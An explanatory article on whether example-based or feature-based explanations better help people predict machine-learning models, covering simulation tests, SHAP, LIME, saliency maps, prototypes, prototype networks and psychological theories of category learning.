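# Example-based and feature-based explanations: which helps people understand and predict AI models

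## What are example-based and feature-based explanations, and how is understanding measured?

Example-based and feature-based explanations are two ways to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A feature-based explanation scores each fact on the application by how strongly it pushed the decision towards approval or rejection. Existing debts might have pushed strongly towards rejection, and a long credit history slightly towards approval. An example-based explanation might show three similar applicants and the model's decision on each. Researchers in explainable AI have developed many methods of both kinds, but it is much less clear which kind better helps people predict what the model will do, especially for applicants whose decisions have not been explained.

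Unlike the loan sketch above, two published examples show what happened to the similar person but leave out the model's decision on that person. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), an account of IBM's explanation software, describes a web demo that compares an applicant named Robert with three earlier customers, all of whom defaulted. Only one of them is much like Robert, with similarity scores of 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) includes a similar notice for a driver whom an insurer's model refused its cheapest rate. The notice describes a past customer with nearly the same age, mileage and share of night driving, who had an accident in the following year. Defaults and accidents are evidence about the world but only indirect evidence about a model that learned from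 them, so someone who wants to predict the model needs its outputs on these cases.

### The members of each family

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it pushed the model's output up or down. The parts are form fields for a loan application, words for a sentence, and pixels or patches of pixels for a photograph. The scores for a photograph usually appear as highlights on the image, forming a saliency map. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known attribution methods, compute the scores differently, but both produce a score for each part.

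Example-based explanations vary in why a case earns its place on the screen. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a design framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, separate three types by the case's features and the model's output on it:

- A similar example, or nearest example, has features close to the applicant's. The model's output on it may be the same or different.
- A typical example, or prototype, stands for a whole class. A standard rejected applicant got the same output as this one but may not resemble them much.
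- A counterfactual example has features close to the applicant's and the opposite output, such as someone with the same record and smaller debts whom the model accepted.

Psychologists use the word exemplar for one particular remembered or displayed case, as opposed to a prototype that stands for the category.

Influential examples come from the data the model learned from. Training-data attribution methods score each training case by its effect on an output. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how the output would change if the model had been trained without a case or with more weight on it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) groups similar and influential training cases together as "samples". The two kinds look alike to a user, but they may be different cases. If a model learned from thousands of nearly identical applicants, losing one would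 hardly change it, however closely that one resembles the current applicant.

The two families also overlap. IBM's software groups explanations that show the smallest change that would alter the model's decision with the feature-based methods, whereas *EUCA* presents them as examples. The "Prototype" method that Hase and Bansal (2020) tested on students in *Evaluating Explainable AI* shows the closest prototype along with importance scores for up to six features, so any success it has can't be credited to examples alone.

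Example-based and feature-based explanations can both be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model's behavior in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the reasons for one rejected loan as an example of a local explanation, and suggest that global knowledge matters more when the aim is to detect bias. Arya and colleagues (2019) illustrate their taxonomy with a hypothetical bank, where a loan officer checks an approval by comparing the applicant with similar applicants who were also approved, a rejected applicant asks which features to change, and an executive wants the overall pattern. A set of prototypes for each class or a ranking of features by their importance across all decisions can serve the executive. A local explanation is harder to use for prediction because the person has to generalize from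 the explained case to a new one.

### Understanding the model and getting the answer right

Someone who judges loan applications well may still be poor at predicting what a model will do with them. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines this distinction with three functions. The function f maps an input X to the true answer, such as whether an applicant would repay, and g maps X to the model's output. The function z marks the model's errors, with z(X) equal to 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree. People have their own approximation of each function, and an experiment measures how far one of these approximations is from the actual function. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and could assign every quantitative measure of behavior to f, g or z.

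Understanding the model means approximating g, and doing the task well means approximating f. Loan officers mostly need f. Rejected applicants may care more about g, and above all about z, since an error is grounds for an appeal. Auditors need to know whether g and z comply with the law. Most explanations are derived from g alone. Chen and colleagues argue that these explanations are therefore enough to teach people g, but that people also need some knowledge of the task to infer f or z. For example, a high score for "age" in a loan decision reveals a mistake only to someone who already has a view on whether age should count.

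Fidelity is the usual measure of how well a person approximates g. It is how often the person correctly predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Yang, Vong and colleagues measured it with an image classifier in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). On each trial, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given to a picture. The trials included twice as many wrong classifications as right ones. The first three rows below show idealized predictors, and the fourth shows the 76 people who saw no explanations.

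| Who predicts the model | Fidelity when the model is right | Fidelity when the model is wrong | Overall fidelity | Answers that match the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone with perfect knowledge of the model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Someone who always sees the true label and assumes the model does too | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
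| Real participants without explanations | 85% | 33% | 50% | about 73% |

The last column can be calculated because there are only two labels, so anyone who fails to predict a wrong output has picked the true label. The third row shows pure belief projection, which means assuming the model will judge a case as you would. This scores perfectly on correctness but worse than chance on fidelity. The real participants leaned the same way. About 73% of their answers were correct about the picture, but those answers predicted the classifier's output no better than chance.

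The high share of errors makes this gap look larger than it would in daily use. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always knows the right answer and assumes the model will give it would reach 90% fidelity. They would seem to understand the model very well, even though they failed to predict any of its mistakes.

### Simulation tests and what makes them fair

Two tests target g directly. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, such as whether it will accept or reject a new applicant. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output will respond to a change in the input, such as whether a rejected applicant would still be rejected with half the debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the counterfactual test asked people what they would have to change to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal supplied the change instead,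 which is easier to run on many items. Researchers now apply both tests to language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines them the same way.

An explanation probably needs different qualities to do well on each test, so a method that does well on one may well do poorly on the other. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, varied the properties of feature attributions, first with simulated users and then with real ones. Faithfulness (accuracy about what the model used) mattered for forward simulation, while robustness (similar inputs getting similar explanations) mattered for counterfactual simulation.

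Forward simulation was also used to judge a public contest. The credit-scoring company FICO gave data scientists the explanations from each entry, without the model's predictions, and asked them to predict the output. Accuracy made up 70% of the score and speed 30%. IBM's winning entry was a model consisting of two rules with three conditions each. The explanation was the model itself, so a judge who applied the rules correctly would always predict the right output. The contest rewarded readability, which is useful but different from helping people predict a model too complicated to write out in full.

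Simulation tests are easy to get wrong, and Hase and Bansal built theirs around the known faults.

**The test items must differ from the explained ones, and the explanation must not give the answer away.** A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees it next to the test item can read off the output without understanding the model. Three earlier studies tested people on the same items they had explained. Examples can also give the answer away, since three close neighbors all labeled "rejected" strongly suggest the same output for the test item. In the counterfactual test, the explanation may stay in view because it describes the original input, while the question is about an altered version.

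**A test of explanations needs a comparison without them.** People learn a lot just from seeing a model's outputs. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted again. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, but seeing the same cases a second time could itself help a little. A separate control group, such as the one in the image experiment, avoids this problem.

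**Right and wrong outputs must be balanced.** The two models in the student experiment were about 81% and 83% accurate on their own test data. On an ordinary sample of cases, a student who ignored the model and always gave the true answer would have scored just as high. If half of the model's outputs are right and half are wrong, that strategy scores 50%. The counterfactual test also needs balance, so half of the changes left the model's output unchanged and half reversed it.

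Hase and Bansal also made participants answer every item, since a method whose explanations cover only a few easy cases would otherwise look better than it is. The students could not look back at the 16 cases while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a forward test of this design partly measures memory.

Replacing human participants with language models creates a newer threat to validity. Human studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model read the explanation in a person's place. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a before-and-after test with both human participants and language-model judges. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), such simulators can predict well without using the explanation, in which case their accuracy is no evidence that the explanation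 would help anyone.

### Joint decisions, overreliance and preference

Many experiments measure how often people make correct decisions with a model's advice, rather than how well they predict the model. The goal is complementary performance, where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested for this on three datasets with a model about as accurate as the participants. The model's advice improved decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Joint accuracy can hide this effect, because accepting more good advice offsets accepting more bad advice.

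Studies therefore need to measure overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong, separately from underreliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure reliance and explain why two simpler measures are inadequate. Trust ratings record an attitude, and people sometimes rely on systems they distrust. Agreement with the model doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will also agree often and decide well.

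Stated preference is the easiest measure to collect, but the least informative about the other measures. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and found that explanations make people feel they understand more, but have mixed effects on how well they understand when tested. The students in the simulation experiment rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons, and these ratings had no detectable relation to whether they then predicted the model's behavior correctly.

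*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares several of these measures. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a certain percentage. Each judgment came with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized (a feature-based explanation, though without scores). One group of participants predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and most said they would prefer the AI that gave examples. Another group made the fat judgment themselves with the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredients, yet most preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients.

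The tie at 64% deserves less weight than the other figures because the prediction task displayed the true fat content. The AI was right on 75% of the plates, so participants who just repeated the truth would have beaten the average. That flaw does not affect the mismatch between preference and performance, which appeared among the participants who made real decisions. Preference was also unstable. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the examples.

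## How are feature attributions, nearest examples and prototypes computed?

A loan model small enough to work out by hand shows what the main methods calculate and what they leave out. The model uses three yes/no answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no: a steady job (J), savings (S) and no debts (D). Its score is 30J + 40·S·D, and an applicant needs 45 for approval. A steady job adds 30 points whatever the other answers are. Having both savings and no debts adds 40 points, but either one alone adds nothing.

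### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. In a game, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In SHAP the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(p-|A|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\bigr)$$

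F is the set of all p features, and A is any group of features that excludes feature i. The function v(A) is the model's output when only the features in A have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The difference in brackets is how much the output changes when feature i also takes the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of A come before i.

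Suppose the baseline is "no" to everything, which scores 0, and the applicant has three yeses, which score 70. The job adds 30 to every group, so its Shapley value is 30. Savings add 40, but only to groups that already contain D. Those groups are {D}, with a weight of 1/6, and {J, D}, with a weight of 1/3, so the Shapley value of savings is 40 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 20. The same calculation gives 20 for D, and the three values add up to 70.

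One natural way to use these scores is to treat them as points and add them up for other applicants:

| Answers that are "yes" | Model's score | Model's decision | Sum of the attributions | Decision the reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Reject | 0 | Reject |
| J | 30 | Reject | 30 | Reject |
| S | 0 | Reject | 20 | Reject |
| D | 0 | Reject | 20 | Reject |
| J, S | 30 | Reject | 50 | **Approve** |
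| J, D | 30 | Reject | 50 | **Approve** |
| S, D | 40 | Reject | 40 | Reject |
| J, S, D | 70 | Approve | 70 | Approve |

The reader expects an applicant with a job and savings to get 50 points and a loan, but the model gives 30 points and rejects the applicant. Showing the reader a rejected applicant with a job and savings would have corrected this mistake. It might not have corrected the other mistake, about the applicant with a job and no debts, because the rejection fits both "savings don't count" and "all three answers must be yes", and these rules give different predictions for that applicant.

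SHAP has made no arithmetical error here. For the applicant with only a job and savings, the same formula gives 30, 0 and 0. The 20 points for savings describe one applicant compared with one baseline, and they don't carry over to someone with debts. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output on this input.
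- Missingness: an absent feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

None of these requires the sum to be right for a different input.

The proof also doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(A) as the model's expected output given the features in A. Suppose that half of all applicants answer yes to each question, and that the answers are independent of each other. The starting point is then the average score of 25, and the applicant with three yeses gets attributions of 15, 15 and 15. The job no longer gets a larger attribution than savings, although the model and the applicant are the same.

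When features are correlated, Shapley attributions can give credit to one the model ignores. If a fourth box, "salaried", always matched the job answer and the model ignored it, the two boxes would share the credit, because learning that someone is salaried would raise the expected score as much as learning that they have a job. Treating features as independent, a common shortcut, would give the ignored box zero, but only by running the model on people who can't exist, such as salaried applicants without a job. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists sensitivity to correlated features among the known failings of Shapley attributions and stresses how much the choice of v affects the scores.

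The other limit is computing time. Three features make 8 groups, but 20 make more than a million, and the exact calculation is NP-hard in general. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly, but only for one particular form of v.

### LIME and saliency maps

LIME replaces the model with a simpler one that should behave similarly near the input. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) describes the steps for a photograph. LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, small regions of similar neighboring pixels. It makes 1,000 versions of the picture with random superpixels switched off, typically by replacing them with an average of their surroundings, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions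 close to the original picture and limiting how many superpixels can have a score. The superpixels with the highest positive scores are the explanation.

The method assumes that the model is roughly linear near the input, and the result depends on how "near" is defined. For the applicant with three yeses, the altered versions could be the eight rows of the table. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is −10 + 30J + 20S + 20D, which gives this applicant 60 rather than 70. If nearly all the weight goes to versions with at most one changed answer, the fit approaches −40 + 30J + 40S + 40D. This fit correctly predicts that losing the savings alone would cut the score to 30, but it gives −10 for an applicant with only a job, when the model gives 30. The score for savings can therefore range from 20 to 40, depending on a setting that the reader of the explanation usually never sees.

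Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression returns Shapley values under one choice of weights, which Kernel SHAP uses. With three features, the six mixed rows get equal weight, and the fit must be exact for "all no" and "all yes". LIME's usual weights have no such justification, and its scores may not add up to the model's output.

Showing only the important superpixels can also make a wrong output look reasonable. Stock and Cisse added faint noise to photographs so that an image classifier mislabeled most of them, then asked people whether the new label was relevant to the picture. People agreed with 22.01% of the labels when they saw the whole picture and 30.80% when they saw only LIME's top eight superpixels. Stock and Cisse count this as a benefit because the explanation shows what in the picture supports the label, but it also hides any evidence against the label.

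Most saliency maps for neural networks use gradients instead of altered inputs. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Using the gradient to measure importance assumes that the effects of tiny changes predict the effects of large ones. If each answer in the loan model can take any value between 0 and 1, the gradients for J, S and D are 30, 40 and 40 for the applicant with three yeses. For the applicant with three noes they are 30, 0 and 0, because increasing savings does nothing while the debts remain. A map of that rejection would leave savings and debts blank, although changing both would add 40 points.

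DeepLIFT avoids this failure by comparing the input with a reference input, so that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. The user has to choose the reference, so the baseline problem returns. Grad-CAM, another popular method, uses gradients to weight the maps in a late layer of the network, so it highlights regions rather than single pixels. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) object in *ProDG* that heat maps of this kind leave users to guess what the model responded to. A bright patch on a tortoise's shell could reflect its color, texture or outline, and each would lead to a different prediction about the next photograph.

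### Nearest examples

Finding the nearest example requires only a set of cases and a way to measure the distance between them, but the choice of measure determines which cases appear. For example, the model gives the applicant with a job, savings and debts 30 points and rejects the application. If distance is the number of answers that differ, three other applicants are equally close: one with a job and savings but no debts (70 points), one with a job and debts but no savings (30), and one with savings and debts but no job (0). Only the first of these got the loan, and comparing that applicant's form with the rejected one shows that the debts made the difference.

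Another way to measure distance uses the two quantities that the model adds up, 30J and 40·S·D. The rejected applicant is at (30, 0), as is everyone with a job who lacks savings, has debts or both. The nearest examples now include an applicant with no savings and no debts, who differs from the rejected applicant in two of the three answers. The approved applicant is at (30, 40), too far away to be included. These neighbors correctly show which applicants the model treats alike, but a person might find them a strange choice, and they include no approved applicant for comparison.

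For a neural network, the equivalent of these two quantities is the list of activations in one of its later layers. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue for distances of this kind in models of tabular data, because standard distances don't reflect which cases the model treats as equivalent. Standard distances have other problems. A column measured in dollars can outweigh one measured in years unless someone rescales them, and there is no obvious distance between two occupations. With hundreds of columns, all cases end up at similar distances from one another, so the nearest case is barely closer than the rest. *Alike Parts* (2026) uses feature attributions to help choose prototypes, favoring those that match a case on the features that matter to the model's prediction.

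Neither kind of distance identifies influential examples, because an example's influence depends on how training changed the model. Showing real cases can also expose private information, which attributions mostly avoid. For example, a bank can't freely show one customer another's finances. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic examples with a mathematical privacy guarantee, but these would also have to stay faithful to the real data.

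### Prototypes and criticisms

Nearest examples change with each new case, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out, whereas prototypes are a fixed set that represents the whole dataset. Bien and Tibshirani's 2011 method draws a ball of fixed size around each candidate prototype. It looks for prototypes whose balls cover as many cases of their own class and as few of other classes as possible, with a penalty for each prototype added.

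MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) presented in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, chooses prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data. "MMD" stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For n cases and a set P of prototypes, minimizing that difference amounts to maximizing

$$Q(P)=\frac{2}{n\,|P|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in P}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{|P|^2}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in P}k(x_i,x_j)$$

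where k is a similarity that is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that explain the paper, labels the first term relevancy and the second redundancy. Prototypes score well for resembling many cases and badly for resembling each other.

Suppose a model rejected ten applicants: six with heavy debts, three with short credit histories, and one with an excellent record but a mistyped income. Let k be 1 for two applicants of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With three prototypes, choosing one applicant of each kind gives Q = 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33. Choosing two with heavy debts and one with a short history gives Q = 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, the highest possible value. The applicant with the mistyped income is left out because only one of the ten rejections is of that kind.

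Criticisms are meant to catch such cases. For every case, MMD-critic computes a witness function, the average similarity to all the data minus the average similarity to the prototypes. It is 0.10 for the mistyped applicant, −0.07 for those with heavy debts and −0.03 for those with short histories. The method chooses criticisms based on the largest absolute values plus a bonus for variety, so it picks the mistyped applicant. Trying every set would take too long on real data, so the algorithm adds one case at a time, whichever raises the objective most. Under certain conditions on k, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible Q.

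Neither formula contains the model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes MMD-critic as a method that works "before the model", on the data alone. The ten applicants above reflect a model only because its output put them in one group. Computing k from a model's activations also makes the prototypes depend on the model. ProtoDash, a variant of MMD-critic, also gives each prototype a weight for its importance.

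The evidence that criticisms help people is thin. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues (NIPS 2016), participants sorted pictures of animals into six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen pictures. The study had only four participants, and the standard deviation with prototypes alone was 41 percentage points. One of the conference's reviewers noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well. Another thought the criticism step looked like ordinary outlier detection, which the paper didn't compare it with.

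### Networks that compare parts

The methods so far explain a model that already exists. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the prototypes into the model instead. Their network, ProtoPNet, recognizes birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. ProtoPNet compares every patch with its learned prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. The similarity of a patch and a prototype is

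$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where d is the distance between their lists of numbers and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. Only the best-matching patch counts for each prototype, and the score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These figures correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

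Two extra terms in the training objective pull each photograph towards at least one prototype of its own species and push it away from the prototypes of other species. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that it can be shown as a real image. A last step adjusts the weights in the sum. The user sees a heat map of the matching region next to the training patch it matched, so the explanation combines a saliency map with an example.

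Chen, Li and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet bases its decisions on the comparisons it displays, whereas saliency maps made after the fact don't explain how a network reaches its decisions. They report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same networks without prototypes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) cites the design as evidence that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate, though it concedes that prototype networks are harder to train.

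Later networks mostly changed how the parts combine. ProtoPShare lets several classes share a part, Deformable ProtoPNet lets the parts shift relative to each other, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree (*Deep Prototype Learning*, 2026). PIP-Net counts only evidence for a class, which makes the sum easier to follow. *OPAL* (2026) reduces the training to a single stage.

### When the network's similarity is not a person's

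ProtoPNet adds up the similarities it displays, but it computes them from lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation works only if the same pairs of patches count as similar for the network and for people. They used bird photographs to test whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

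To find patches that the network rates as similar but people don't, researchers added noise too faint for people to notice and tried to move a prototype's match to the wrong place, so that a prototype of a bird's head might match the stomach. They tried this on the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted a success if any of the five matches moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one version of the network and 93.0% with another. This is a worst case, because the attacker must be able to compute the network's gradients.

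In the other test, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. People can barely tell these from the originals, but the network learned to use the traces of compression. It classified about 80% of test photographs correctly when they had the same compression as in training, but only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed originals. The explanations showed only bird parts that looked alike, so they did not reveal that the network relied on compression. Anyone who used them to predict the output on an uncompressed photograph would have had no reason to expect a change.

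Both problems can be partly fixed. Training on deliberately disturbed photographs cut the success rate of the noise attack to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. For the compression problem, randomly compressing training photographs of all species raised accuracy on the originals to between 76% and 78% and made the similarities much steadier, though not completely steady. This remedy requires someone to anticipate that compression could be a problem.

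Another response is to state what the similarity consists of. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds text to each prototype stating how important hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation are. The method measures this by changing one property, such as the color, and checking whether the prototype still matches. This is in effect a feature attribution for an example, and it would stop someone from wrongly assuming that a red patch matched because it was red. It covers only the listed properties, which don't include compression. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, still lists the unclear meaning of the similarity score as an open problem and recommends the same kind of controlled change.

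Newer designs haven't reliably closed the gap. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of explanations for how well the prototype resembled the matched region. TesNet was the only later method that didn't do worse than the original ProtoPNet. *ProtoMask* (2025) found that several prototype networks relied heavily on the background. It uses image segmentation to tie prototypes to distinct objects or parts.

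Some recent methods extract prototypes from an already trained network instead of training a special one. EPIC reorganizes the network's last layer so that each channel responds to one recognizable thing, without changing any prediction, and then shows image regions that activate the channel strongly. ProDG, by Borycki and colleagues, replaces real images with generated ones that activate a chosen channel as purely as possible. This solves the privacy problem, but the generated images aren't real cases, so no one can use them to check the model's record, and viewers still have to guess what the images have in common.

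A more formal approach is to find a minimal set of facts that guarantees the output, which logicians call an abductive explanation. In the loan model, "has debts" guarantees rejection, because no other answers can lift the score above 30. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the idea to a range of prototype networks, where the facts are about how similar the input is to prototypes. The guarantee depends on similarity as the network measures it, so a person who judges a new photograph by eye can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

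## How do people learn categories from examples, prototypes and rules?

When people see a few loan applicants that a model rejected and try to guess which others it will reject, they are learning a category from examples. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for decades, mostly with invented categories. In a typical experiment, participants see dot patterns, shapes or nonsense words one at a time, sort each into one of two groups, and find out whether they were right. In many experiments, they then sort new items without feedback. Their answers on the new items are the most informative, because people who learn in quite different ways can give the same answers on the old ones. The main use of categories is also to help people deal with new items. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that someone who recognizes an apple can infer how it will taste and that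 it will bruise if dropped.

The main theories disagree about whether people remember an average member of the category, the individual members, or a rule and its exceptions.

### Prototypes

According to prototype theory, people average the members of a category they have seen and compare each new item with that average. The classic evidence is Michael Posner and Steven Keele's 1968 experiment with random dot patterns. They made each category by moving the dots of one pattern, the prototype, in various ways. Participants learned to classify the distorted patterns without seeing the prototype, yet they later classified it more easily than other new patterns from the same category. According to the study's abstract (reproduced by Psychology Software Tools), people who learned more varied patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. An average alone can't explain this, because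 it doesn't record how varied the patterns were. Posner and Keele did not determine whether people form the prototype during learning or only when they first see it in the test.

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found similar effects in everyday categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis showed that typical members share many features with other members of their category and few with members of neighboring categories, even if no feature is common to all members. But Rosch warned in 1978 that these effects don't prove that people store prototypes.

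The results of a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth are also hard to interpret. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The 108 participants learned which fictional people belonged to which of two clubs, based on age, education and marital status. They classified the prototypical member of each club best, and accuracy fell with each feature that differed from the prototype. But half of the participants had seen the prototypes before training. The Hayes-Roths said the order was the same in both halves but published only the combined ratings.

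### Exemplars

According to exemplar theory, people store individual cases and classify a new item by its similarity to all of them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the first influential version, the context model, in 1978. They designed one of their experiments so that the two theories would make opposite predictions. The items were shapes that varied in form, size, color and position, with two possible values each, here written as 1 and 0:

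- Group A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Group B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

People were more accurate on the item 1010 than on 1110, although a prototype learner should find 1110 at least as easy. The prototype of group A is 1111. Item 1110 matches it on three features and 1010 matches it on only two of those three, so the prediction holds whichever features get the most attention. However, 1010 differs by a single feature from two other members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 differs by a single feature from one other member of A and two members of B. In the context model, each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity between two items by a number below 1. If that number is 0.2 for every feature, the model's probability of classifying the item as A is 0.92 for 1010 and 0.76 for 1110.

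The context model needs a rule for how fast similarity falls as items become more different. Roger Shepard proposed one in 1987, after examining data on colors, shapes and speech sounds from people and, in one case, pigeons. Shepard's law is that the tendency to treat two items alike falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them, which is how far apart they seem to the learner. Researchers estimate this distance by placing the items on a map so that pairs that people often confuse are close together. Each extra unit of distance reduces similarity to about 37% of its previous value.

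Shepard derived the law from uncertainty about how far a category extends. Suppose that a berry makes someone ill, and that all berries within some interval of sizes have the same effect. If the interval has length L and could lie anywhere around the first berry, the chance that it also contains a second berry at distance d is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L. The person doesn't know L and has to average over the possible lengths. If their probability density is Le^(−L), the average is exactly exponential:

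$$\int_d^\infty\left(1-\frac{d}{L}\right)L\,e^{-L}\,dL=e^{-d}$$

Other plausible assumptions about L give curves of roughly the same shape.

Robert Nosofsky combined the context model with Shepard's law in the generalized context model, which remains the standard exemplar model. It calculates the probability of putting item i in category A in three steps:

$$d_{ij}=c\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|$$

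$$s_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$$

$$P(A\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in A}s_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in A}s_{ij}+\sum_{j\in B}s_{ij}}$$

Here x is an item's value on feature k, and j is a stored case. The attention weights w add up to 1 and set how much a difference on each feature counts. The sensitivity c sets how sharply the person tells cases apart. The second step turns distance into similarity, and the third compares the categories by their total similarity to the item.

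Changing the attention weights can reverse a person's answer even if they remember the same examples. Suppose someone remembers two loan applicants. The approved one had the same debts as a new applicant but was 3 units older, and the rejected one was the same age but had 2 units more debt. With equal weights and c = 2, the distances to the approved and rejected applicants are 3 and 2, so the probability that the person expects approval is 0.27. If debts get 90% of the attention, the distances become 0.6 and 3.6, and the probability rises to 0.95.

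A model with this many adjustable numbers could be fitted to the results after the fact. Nosofsky's *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* reduced that risk by measuring the distances in a separate task. People learned to identify 16 items individually, and the distances were estimated from which items they confused. The model then accurately predicted how people sorted the same items in four categorization tasks, but only if it allowed attention to shift between tasks.

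Exemplar theory can also explain Posner and Keele's main result without a stored prototype. Suppose a category has members at 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a single scale, with c = 1. The average, 3, is not a member, but its total similarity to the members is 1.01, compared with 0.87 for another new item at 5.5, because 3 is fairly close to all four members.

### Rules with exceptions

Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley proposed a third account in 1994, the rule-plus-exception model. In this model, people first look for a simple rule based on one feature, such as "large shapes are in group A", and keep it if it works well enough. If no single feature works, they try combinations of features. They then memorize the few items that break the rule, though often only some of each item's features.

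The search is partly random, so people who see the same items can end up with different rules and exceptions. The average of their answers may resemble prototype or exemplar learning even if no individual learned that way. Any experiment that reports only group averages can therefore misidentify how individuals learned.

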